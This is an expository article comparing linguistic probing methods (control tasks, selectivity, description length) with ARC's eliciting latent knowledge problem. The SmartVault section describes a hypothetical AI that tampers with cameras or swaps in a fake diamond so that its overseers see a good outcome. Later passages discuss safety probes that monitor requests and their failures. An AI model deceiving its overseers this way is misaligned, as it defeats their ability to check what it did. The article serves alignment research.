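# What linguistic probing and eliciting latent knowledge each ask of a probe

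## Probes, and two questions put to them

In machine learning, a probe is a small model trained to read some property from the internal activity of a larger one. Given the numbers that a language model computes on the way to its output, a probe might return the part of speech of a word, the tense of a sentence, or an estimate of whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, began using probes around 2015 to find out what their networks had learned about grammar and meaning.

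In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems acting in people's interests, asked how people could get a model to report what it knows about events they cannot observe themselves. ARC called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A probe is the obvious first tool to try, and by then NLP researchers had spent six years working out how to judge one. Their standards may not carry over to ELK, because the two groups want rather different things from a probe.

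### How a probe works

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and outputs a new list of numbers. That list is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. It is a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Nobody decides what the individual numbers inside a neural network stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are right, and what the numbers represent is a by-product. An engineer who wants to know whether a translation system tracks verb tense cannot just look for a variable with that name. Belinkov (2021) gives this opacity as a main motive for research on probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method.

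To train a probe, researchers first freeze a trained model so that its weights no longer change. They run labelled examples through it and save the vector that each one produces at a chosen layer. They then train a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict the labels from the saved vectors without seeing the original input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers that take readings at many places in the network without changing it.

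The simplest version is a linear probe. For a representation $h$ it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row for each possible label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, the vector $b$ shifts those sums up or down, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The label with the largest sum wins. A multilayer probe inserts a step in the middle:

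$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. The nonlinear probe can separate groups of vectors that no flat boundary could divide, which helps if the network stores a property nonlinearly. But a strong enough probe can also learn the task largely from the labels, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed correcting for this with selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the task minus the same probe's accuracy on random labels.

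### Part-of-speech tags from word vectors

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, ran a very simple probing experiment on word embeddings. These are fixed vectors, one per word, that an algorithm computes from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text. The probe, a linear classifier, had to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, without its spelling or the sentence around it. Köhn took the right answers from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with the grammar marked on every word. With skip-gram vectors, a popular kind produced by learning to predict a word's neighbours, the probe got 94.4% of the tags right.

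Köhn compared this accuracy with a floor and a rough ceiling. The floor was the score from always guessing the most common class. The ceiling was the score from giving every word its own most frequent class, because a vector that stays the same in every sentence cannot separate the past tense "put" from the present tense "put". The better embeddings came close to the ceiling. A linear classifier of this sort divides the space into regions without dents or gaps, exactly one per class, so high accuracy means that the nouns mostly sit together in one region and the verbs in another.

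An earlier group had sorted skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters, given each cluster one tag, and reached at most 85.8% accuracy. Köhn suspected that the clustering had discarded information. If so, the accuracy depends on both the vectors and the method used to read tags from them, which is easy to forget when only a single figure is reported.

Hewitt and Liang repeated the exercise four years later on ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word changes with the sentence it appears in. They trained a linear probe on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags. It got 97.2% right on held-out sentences, and a multilayer probe got 97.3%. The held-out sentences were newspaper text from the same collection as the training sentences, annotated in the same style. Testing on new examples of the same kind as the training data is called *in-distribution* testing.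 It catches a probe that has merely memorized its training sentences, but it doesn't measure how the probe would do on text messages or contracts. That gap was tolerable for a study of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

### From words to sentences

According to Köhn, researchers had until then tested word embeddings mostly by checking whether related words had similar vectors and by solving analogies, such as "Rome is to Italy as Oslo is to what?" Others added the embeddings to a larger system, such as a parser, and checked whether it improved. An improvement gave engineers a reason to use the embeddings but showed little about what information they contained. Köhn's paper and another at the same conference tried to identify that information. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained logistic regression, in effect a linear probe,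 to recover facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. For 260 countries, they had 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, and 707 numerical ones, such as fertility rates. On countries absent from training, they got 90% of the yes-or-no attributes right, compared with 86% for always guessing the majority answer.

The probe ranked countries by telephone calling code surprisingly well, but did worse than guessing the average when predicting the numeric country codes set by an international standard. Calling codes follow geography (those beginning with 2 are mostly African), while the standard's codes are roughly alphabetical. So the probe probably relied on information about location in the vectors, not on anything like a telephone code.

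Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) applied the method to neural machine translation. According to Belinkov, they wanted to know how much syntax the system had learned, since none had been built in. In the same year, Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and introduced the name "probes". They placed linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and found that the error in naming what was in a picture fell almost steadily from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. Since a layer cannot add information about the picture, they explained the fall by saying that depth makes the information easier to extract. They noted that the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain everything the photograph does, but a person near the lion could make use of only the photograph.

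By 2018 the method had a fairly standard form. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) published ten probing tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. The tasks ranged from predicting sentence length to predicting the tense of the main verb, and each had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from one corpus of books. They deliberately kept the questions simple. A question about tense leaves less room for confusion than one about whether a film review is favourable, because it is hard to tell what information a system used to classify a review correctly.

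Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form from the training sentences appeared in the test sentences, so a probe for the main verb's tense could not succeed just by memorizing a list of past-tense verbs. But writers tend to stick to one tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe that had learned to detect the most common tense instead would therefore score very well. Exposing it requires sentences like "He says they came, ate and left", where the main verb is in the present tense but most of the verbs are in the past. Writing them is tedious but not difficult, because anyone who knows English can write a few hundred and label them correctly.

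Linguistic probing continues, though it has shrunk. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in current language models and found that 85% of the 147 studies with probes reported recovering syntactic information. They acknowledge that journals and conferences prefer positive results, and they caution that recovering a property does not show that the model uses it. Among the papers they reviewed, probing studies of BERT-like models dropped from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's criticisms appeared.

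### Probes that people act on

Developers also use probes as alarms. Google DeepMind has deployed them in Gemini, its main language model, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Because Gemini computes its activations anyway, adding a probe costs almost nothing, while having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. For this use, a probe's performance outside its training distribution matters a great deal. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to handle them.

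*False Sense of Security* (2025) documents a similar weakness in probes that screen for malicious requests. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that used alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They had learned to detect trigger words along with, or instead of, harm.

Still, people found these failures by reading the prompts, deciding which were dangerous, and comparing their judgments with the probe's output. ARC's problem concerns cases where nobody can do this.

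### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the ARC report that introduced the problem, explains it through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The SmartVault holds a diamond and is full of locks, sensors and other machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People judge whether the outcomes in some of these predicted videos seem good. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted video looks good.

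Some of those sequences protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. These outcomes look the same on video, so the search can't distinguish them. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable enough system would find plans that fool those too. They also dislike a setup in which the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault itself.

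To predict correctly what a doctored camera will show, the predictor must somehow have inferred that the actions doctor the camera. In that loose sense it "knows" about the tampering, and the information should be somewhere in its activations. If people could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state, they could reject every plan that ends in tampering without understanding how any of the plans work. ARC calls the component that answers a *reporter*, and a probe that outputs yes or no is a simple reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that "latent" in the problem's name refers to what is hidden from the person who asks.

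One could train such a probe as Köhn did, by collecting simple episodes in which people can see what became of the diamond, labelling them, fitting the probe and testing it on held-out episodes of the same sort. The probe might score 99%, but the owner wants to use it on episodes too intricate for anyone to follow, and has no labels for those. The owner also can't write test examples, as the English speaker did for tense, in which the diamond appears to be present but isn't and people can't tell. A probe that had learned to report what a person would conclude from the video would therefore pass every available test.

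### What each answer is for

Side by side, the questions are these:

- *The linguist's question:* is this property encoded here?
- *ARC's question:* will this readout tell us what the model knows when we cannot check?

Answering yes to the linguist's question does not answer ARC's. Christiano and colleagues more or less assume that the model encodes the tampering, since otherwise there would be nothing to elicit. They question whether a probe trained on easy cases will detect the tampering itself or something that merely correlates with it in those cases, as location correlated with calling codes.

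The people who rely on an answer to the linguist's question are mostly other researchers, who want to know what a network learns from text, which layer to look at, or which embeddings to build a parser on. Average accuracy on ordinary sentences is enough for them, and three wrong tags in a hundred do no harm. If they draw the wrong conclusion from that average, the literature contains a false claim about ELMo until somebody publishes a better control. That can waste a few years of work, but the sentences and their labels remain available, so anyone can re-examine them and correct the error.

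The SmartVault's owner relies on the probe's readout for each plan, so the probe's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the chosen plan will keep the diamond safe. Suppose the probe is right about 999 plans in 1,000 and the search covers a million plans. The probe will misjudge about 1,000 of them. The search picks the plan that scores best with the camera and the probe together, so if even one misjudged plan yields a flawless video of a fake diamond, that plan is a strong candidate to win. If it wins, the owner loses the diamond, and because the camera still shows one, the loss doesn't produce a corrected label for training a better probe.

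## Encoding and selectivity in linguistic probing

A probe's high accuracy may come more from what the probe learned from its labels than from the representation. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt illustrates this with a camera. People can train a network to classify the camera's pictures, but they don't conclude that the camera has learned to classify. Similarly, if a language model's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a strong enough probe can recover from them anything it could have recovered from the sentence.

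Researchers would like to know whether a model has developed a notion of a property such as tense. As Hewitt explains, they can only test whether a certain family of probes, trained in a certain way on a certain dataset, predicts tense on held-out examples better from the model's vectors than from a baseline representation. In this limited sense, a property is *encoded* when a probe can predict it, and how easily the probe can do so is a separate question. Most of the disagreement since 2018 has been about which baseline and which family of probes to use.

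### Probing an untrained network

One baseline is the same network before training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, on four tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word). They added an untrained LSTM with random weights and used the same kind of probe on every network, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

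With all the labelled sentences available, the probe got 97.0% of part-of-speech tags right on the best trained network and 93.8% on the untrained one. Giving each word its most frequent tag gets 89.9%. The untrained network also did well on supertags, a set of 1,327 much finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The probe got 85.4% of these right on the untrained network and 93.1% on the best trained one, compared with 71.6% for giving each word its most frequent supertag.

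A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but its computation is fixed, and the vector it produces for a word retains information about nearby words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying those neighbours and memorizing which combinations went with which tags. To check, they cut the probe's training data to 1% of the sentences, which left far fewer combinations to memorize. Accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the most-frequent-tag baseline, which was now 81.8%, while accuracy on the best trained network was still 94.8%. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word instead of a tag, accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones.

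So the gap between 93.8 and 97.0 understates how much training improves the representation. But this baseline changes the representation, not the probe, so it doesn't directly measure how much a probe can memorize.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang kept the representation and changed the labels. Their construction relies on the difference between a word *type*, the word in the abstract, and a *token*, one occurrence of it in a text. The *control task* for part-of-speech tagging takes four steps:

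1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in real text.
3. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for type $v$, the correct tags for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$. For example, "dog" might be assigned the preposition tag, and it would then have that tag in every sentence.

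Because the draw is random, no language model can have learned these labels in advance. Because a word always keeps its label, the probe can learn them, by identifying the word from its vector and recalling the tag. On words that never occurred in training it can only guess. If a share $r$ of the test tokens belong to types that occurred in training, and guessing succeeds with probability $g$, the best accuracy to expect is

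$$r + (1-r)\,g$$

Selectivity subtracts the control accuracy that the probe actually reaches from its accuracy on the linguistic task.

Hewitt and Liang ran this on the first layer of ELMo with two linguistic tasks. The first was tagging. In the second, probes identified the word that each word depends on grammatically (in "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked"). The control for the second task assigned each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for such pairs is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair by multiplying the two words' vectors together through a matrix of weights.

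| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, a technique that randomly blanks out part of the input during training.)

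Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore warn against crediting the representation with the small gain. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random tags. Still, low selectivity shows only that a probe of this design could have reached a high score by memorizing. A separate probe was trained on the real tags, and it may not have needed to memorize them.

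On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task's arbitrary rules than on English syntax. This control is presumably easier to memorize than the tagging control because it has three rules to choose from rather than 45 tags, so a selectivity of 6.6 here isn't directly comparable to 26.0 on tagging. The multilayer probes also had an advantage on syntax, and Hewitt and Liang accept that such a probe might be useful for information that a bilinear function can't extract.

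"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested six ways of constraining probes. Dropout, the most popular, did little for most of the multilayer probes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The tagging probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and about 12 on random ones, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were evidently far bigger than tagging required.

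Selectivity can also change which layer seems preferable. Several earlier studies had found slightly better tagging from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also scored higher on the first layer, with 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut to its tag. Hewitt's post adds that the figures only reopen the question. The effect of selectivity is more striking in a comparison with an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on ELMo's word vectors after an untrained LSTM had mixed them, and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity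 was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer, so the probe was much less able to rely on word identity on the second layer.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also reflects the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability $p$, a good code can send that tag in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is a half and about 0.015 bits when $p$ is 0.99. A good probe therefore saves many bits, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

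In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree beforehand on its design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a small block of tags without compression, both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the tags. The total length is

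$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible tags, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of tags sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on those $t_i$ examples. The $x$'s are vectors and the $y$'s are tags. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. With 950,028 tagged words and 45 tags, the first block costs about 950 times 5.5 bits, or 5.2 kilobits. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorize word by word, it keeps meeting new words, and each of those is expensive.

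Their other method, the *variational code*, sends the probe explicitly. More precise weights take more bits to send, so a probe that needs many exact weights has a longer description than one that works with a few rough ones.

A probe with two hidden layers, trained on the first layer of ELMo, reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code was 96 and 515. The accuracies differ by less than six points, but both codes are more than five times as long for the random tags. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. From two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

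Accuracy and code length can even rank two tasks in opposite orders. On ELMo's bottom layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 267 kilobits in the variational code and the real ones took 163. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is simply wrong here, which seems harsh. A random tag depends only on the word, so the bottom layer contains everything the probe needs to find it, whereas a real tag can also depend on the sentence. The accuracies correctly reflect that difference, though they don't measure how much memorizing the random tags took.

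Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with different random seeds, ELMo's first and second layers sometimes swapped order when ranked by accuracy, but their code lengths stayed well apart. On a larger corpus, they compared trained ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the bottom layer. Tagging accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model, with an online code length of 192 kilobits, and 95.7% for the copy, with 294 kilobits.

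### The objection from information theory

Selectivity and description length both count against powerful probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation $R$ carries about a label $T$. The natural measure is mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. Here $H(T)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known.
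2. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, in bits, is never below it. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
3. The better the probe, the closer the bound is to the true value. Researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.
4. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and computation cannot create information about the label. So $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
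5. If the network never produces the same vector for words in two different contexts, one could in principle work back from the vector to the sentence. Then the computation has lost nothing either, and $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

If this is right, a contextual representation holds exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe. A perfect probe on BERT, the language model that Pimentel and colleagues studied, would measure how much parts of speech depend on context, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it. They accept this conclusion and say that, on these terms, searching for syntax in contextual vectors makes no sense.

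The assumption in step 5 is mild. A vector space has uncountably many points and there are only countably many sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector. This argument ignores the fact that computers round numbers. The same reasoning should apply to most untrained networks, and it fits what Zhang and Bowman found when they trained their probe on plenty of data.

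Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing. But memorizing is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning its words. The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs of a name and of a plural into a distinction that ELMo does not make. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues think the example supports the more powerful nonlinear probe, because it made fewer mistakes overall and was therefore less likely to misrepresent what the vectors contain.

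In place of control tasks they proposed *control functions*, which degrade the representation and leave the labels alone. A typical control function $c$ swaps each contextual vector for a fixed one that depends only on the word type, for instance from fastText, a standard set of word embeddings. The *gain* is the information that the swap loses:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

They estimated this for BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits to begin with, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's, for a gain of 0.16 bits. But the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, including Turkish, where it was −0.13 bits. A negative gain is impossible under their theory, because degrading a vector cannot add information to it. They attribute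 the negative estimates to the difficulty of training good enough probes on limited data.

### Ease of extraction

That explanation is also the best reply to their argument. BERT's vectors for Turkish contained the information, but the probes couldn't extract it. Mutual information doesn't measure this difficulty. A sentence encrypted with a fixed key still contains, in principle, all the original information about which words are verbs, but no ordinary probe will find them. Alain and Bengio had made a similar point about the raw bytes of a photograph. So step 1 is the weak step. Linguists who train small probes mostly want to know whether a network has made a property easy to read. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this in the same paper and recommend that future research define ease of extraction rigorously.

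Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's loss into parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

The KL term, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's predictions $q_\theta$ are from $p$, the best predictions anyone could make from $R$. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction, and Pimentel and colleagues rejected it as a false choice.

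The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Suppose that two layers both preserve the whole sentence, so that $I(T;R)$ is the same for both. If a certain kind of probe still has a lower loss on one of them, the entire difference must lie in the KL term, which depends on how closely that kind of probe, with that much training data, can approach the best possible predictions. Comparing the layers then shows how easily the probe can extract the information from each, and the comparison makes sense only for a stated kind of probe and amount of training data.

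Zhu and Rudzicz also concluded that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. If both are measured by loss instead of accuracy, each equals a true quantity of information minus an error. Each error is the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. Zhu and Rudzicz show that when the randomization is ideal, the two errors differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

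The proof assumes, though, that the control labels are independent of the representation, in which case no probe could do better than guessing. Hewitt and Liang's labels are determined by the word type, which a probe can read from the vector, and a linear probe got 71.2% of them right this way. The error on their control task therefore still depends on how well the probe memorizes, so the equivalence does not strictly hold for control tasks like theirs.

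Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also support the equivalence less strongly than they suggest. They ranked probes from more than 10,000 configurations by each criterion and report that the rankings highly agree. The correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They defend these figures by noting that two rankings by the same criterion, one measured by accuracy and the other by loss, correlate no better (0.06 to 0.18). That seems a reason to distrust fine-grained rankings of probes by any of these measures. Their practical advice, to use some control instead of relying on raw performance, doesn't depend on the equivalence.

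### How strong a probe should be

Later in 2020, some of the same researchers took a more moderate position in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which showed that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only criterion. Researchers who care only about accuracy end up building the best possible tagger, which is ordinary engineering. If they care only about simplicity, they will conclude that the best representation is a one-hot vector, which identifies the word with a single 1 and contains nothing else. This is because a very simple probe can't exploit much beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot vector supplies in the plainest form.

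"Pareto Probing" proposed training many probes of different complexity and keeping those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. The resulting curve, called a Pareto frontier, shows how accurate a probe can be on a given representation at each level of complexity. In part-of-speech labelling, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This was partly because the task is easy, since just looking up each word's label in the training data already gets 86% right in English. On full parsing, in which the probe must recover the grammatical tree of the whole sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English on a summary of the curve, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

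Researchers have not since agreed on a standard probe strength. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) cites both sides and uses a single hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses nonlinear probes and defends them with control tasks, on which accuracy was well below accuracy on the real tasks in all five cases. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trains 1,272 probes with 1,024 hidden units and also uses a control task to screen the results. It warns that a larger probe, or one trained for much longer, could fit almost any structure.

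*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's, and takes a negative result to mean that the extra capacity is capturing spurious correlations. Hewitt and Liang's tagging figures would give 4.5 minus 26.0, or −21.5, but nearly all of that difference arises because the nonlinear probe memorizes random tags better. It was also slightly more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and the subtraction doesn't show whether memorization contributed to that accuracy. Sometimes the added capacity hardly matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks trained on artificial tasks such as tracking nested brackets. On one network, a nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and a linear probe 0.961. On a differently trained network, the nonlinear probe did worse, scoring 0.525 against 0.560.

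Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right family of probes from first principles. They prove that if two models give identical output scores on every input, then under standard conditions the final-layer vectors of one are an affine transformation of the other's, that is, an invertible matrix followed by a shift. A property shouldn't look easy to read in one model and hard in the other merely because their coordinates differ, so the family of probes should stay the same under these transformations. Lee and Kondor also want the family to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Linear probes are the case of degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

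This gives a principled next step to researchers who find linear probes too weak. On a task that required combining information from two words, a restricted degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Multilayer probes fall outside the theorem because adding two of them generally requires a wider probe, so probes of a fixed width don't form a linear space. The theorem doesn't show that they are illegitimate. Their first matrix can absorb a change of coordinates, and defining "shallow" by the number of hidden units would not exclude them.

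### Words, sentences and recurring items

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. The best possible control accuracy is $r + (1-r)g$, where $r is the fraction of test items that also occur in training and $g$ is the accuracy from guessing. In ordinary text, most test words also occur in the training data, so $r$ is close to 1 and a probe that can memorize labels scores highly. Sentences rarely recur. If every sentence gets its own random label and no test sentence occurred in training, $r$ is zero and the best possible score is $g$, so a huge probe and a tiny one will do equally badly on the control.

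*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that memorization can help the control probe in some of its tests of linear probes on Pythia. In tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, the training and test sets share word types, so the control probe can do well by memorizing them. Memorizing doesn't help in tasks about the statistics of word sequences, because the two sets have no sequence in common.

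Other recent studies have extended the method further without accounting for the difference. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Its control gives each question a fixed random answer from A to D, and it reports selectivity above 25 points for the main probe as evidence that the result doesn't come from the probe's capacity. But it uses cross-validation, so the probe is always tested on questions outside its training set. No probe could predict random answers to those questions, whatever its size, so this control cannot detect a probe with too much capacity. The control in *Refit the Probe*, which shuffles labels between whole sequences, has the same limit. Its control probes stayed at the baseline, for instance between 0.498 and 0.502 where guessing gives 0.500. Such controls can still catch mistakes, such as test examples that have leaked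 into the training data. For sentence-level properties, Belinkov instead recommends training the language model itself on data where the property never varies, then checking whether a probe can predict the property anyway.

Where words do recur, high selectivity is good evidence that a probe did not achieve its accuracy by memorizing individual words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also takes it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That is true in the sense that one can predict the property from the vectors, but it doesn't show that the probe has found the property itself, or that the model uses it. For example, ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, so they probably encode capitalization, and a probe for proper nouns could rely on capitals alone. Selectivity would stay high, because the control task's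 labels are random and capitals would not help the control probe predict them. The proper-noun probe would be accurate on newspaper text, where names nearly always have a capital, but would make mistakes on a headline set entirely in capitals.

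## What eliciting latent knowledge asks of a reporter

Researchers use selectivity and description length to evaluate a particular probe on a particular network, whereas ARC's standard applies more generally, to a method for building reporters. One bad answer can be enough to reject the method.

### The problem statement

Christiano and colleagues start from a model that somebody would want to build anyway, such as the SmartVault's predictor. They call it the *unaligned benchmark*. It consists of an architecture $M_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures how badly the model does its task, and an algorithm that searches for weights with a low loss. To solve ELK for this benchmark, a researcher has to supply a modified architecture $M_\theta^+$ and a way to train it. The modified model produces the same outputs as the original and can then answer a question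 in ordinary language. It must meet four conditions:

1. Training it takes about as much computation as training the benchmark.
2. It runs in about the same time.
3. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
4. When somebody asks a question $Q$, it does not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer $A'$.

Conditions 1 to 3 are there because developers compete. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas, and one reader suggested rewarding the predictor for having neurons that people find easy to interpret. Someone replied that the best predictor might work in a way that people can't interpret at all. A developer who accepted the restriction could then end up with a worse predictor than a competitor who didn't. Developers can tolerate a larger proportional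 increase in the cost of training the reporter. If training it costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling that cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's training cost.

An ordinary probe easily meets the first three conditions because it leaves the predictor frozen and adds very little arithmetic. It can usually answer only one fixed question, but that is acceptable to ARC, since Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single question about the diamond. Whether a probe qualifies as a reporter therefore depends on condition 4.

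ARC has no formal definition of "knows", only a list of informal signs, such as that the model relies on the fact to make good predictions. Christiano and colleagues argue that they can do without a definition for now, because the methods they have examined fail in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew better.

### Only questions with clear answers

Condition 4 covers only questions that people already understand and that would have an obvious answer to anyone who knew what had happened. ARC calls this *narrow elicitation*. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

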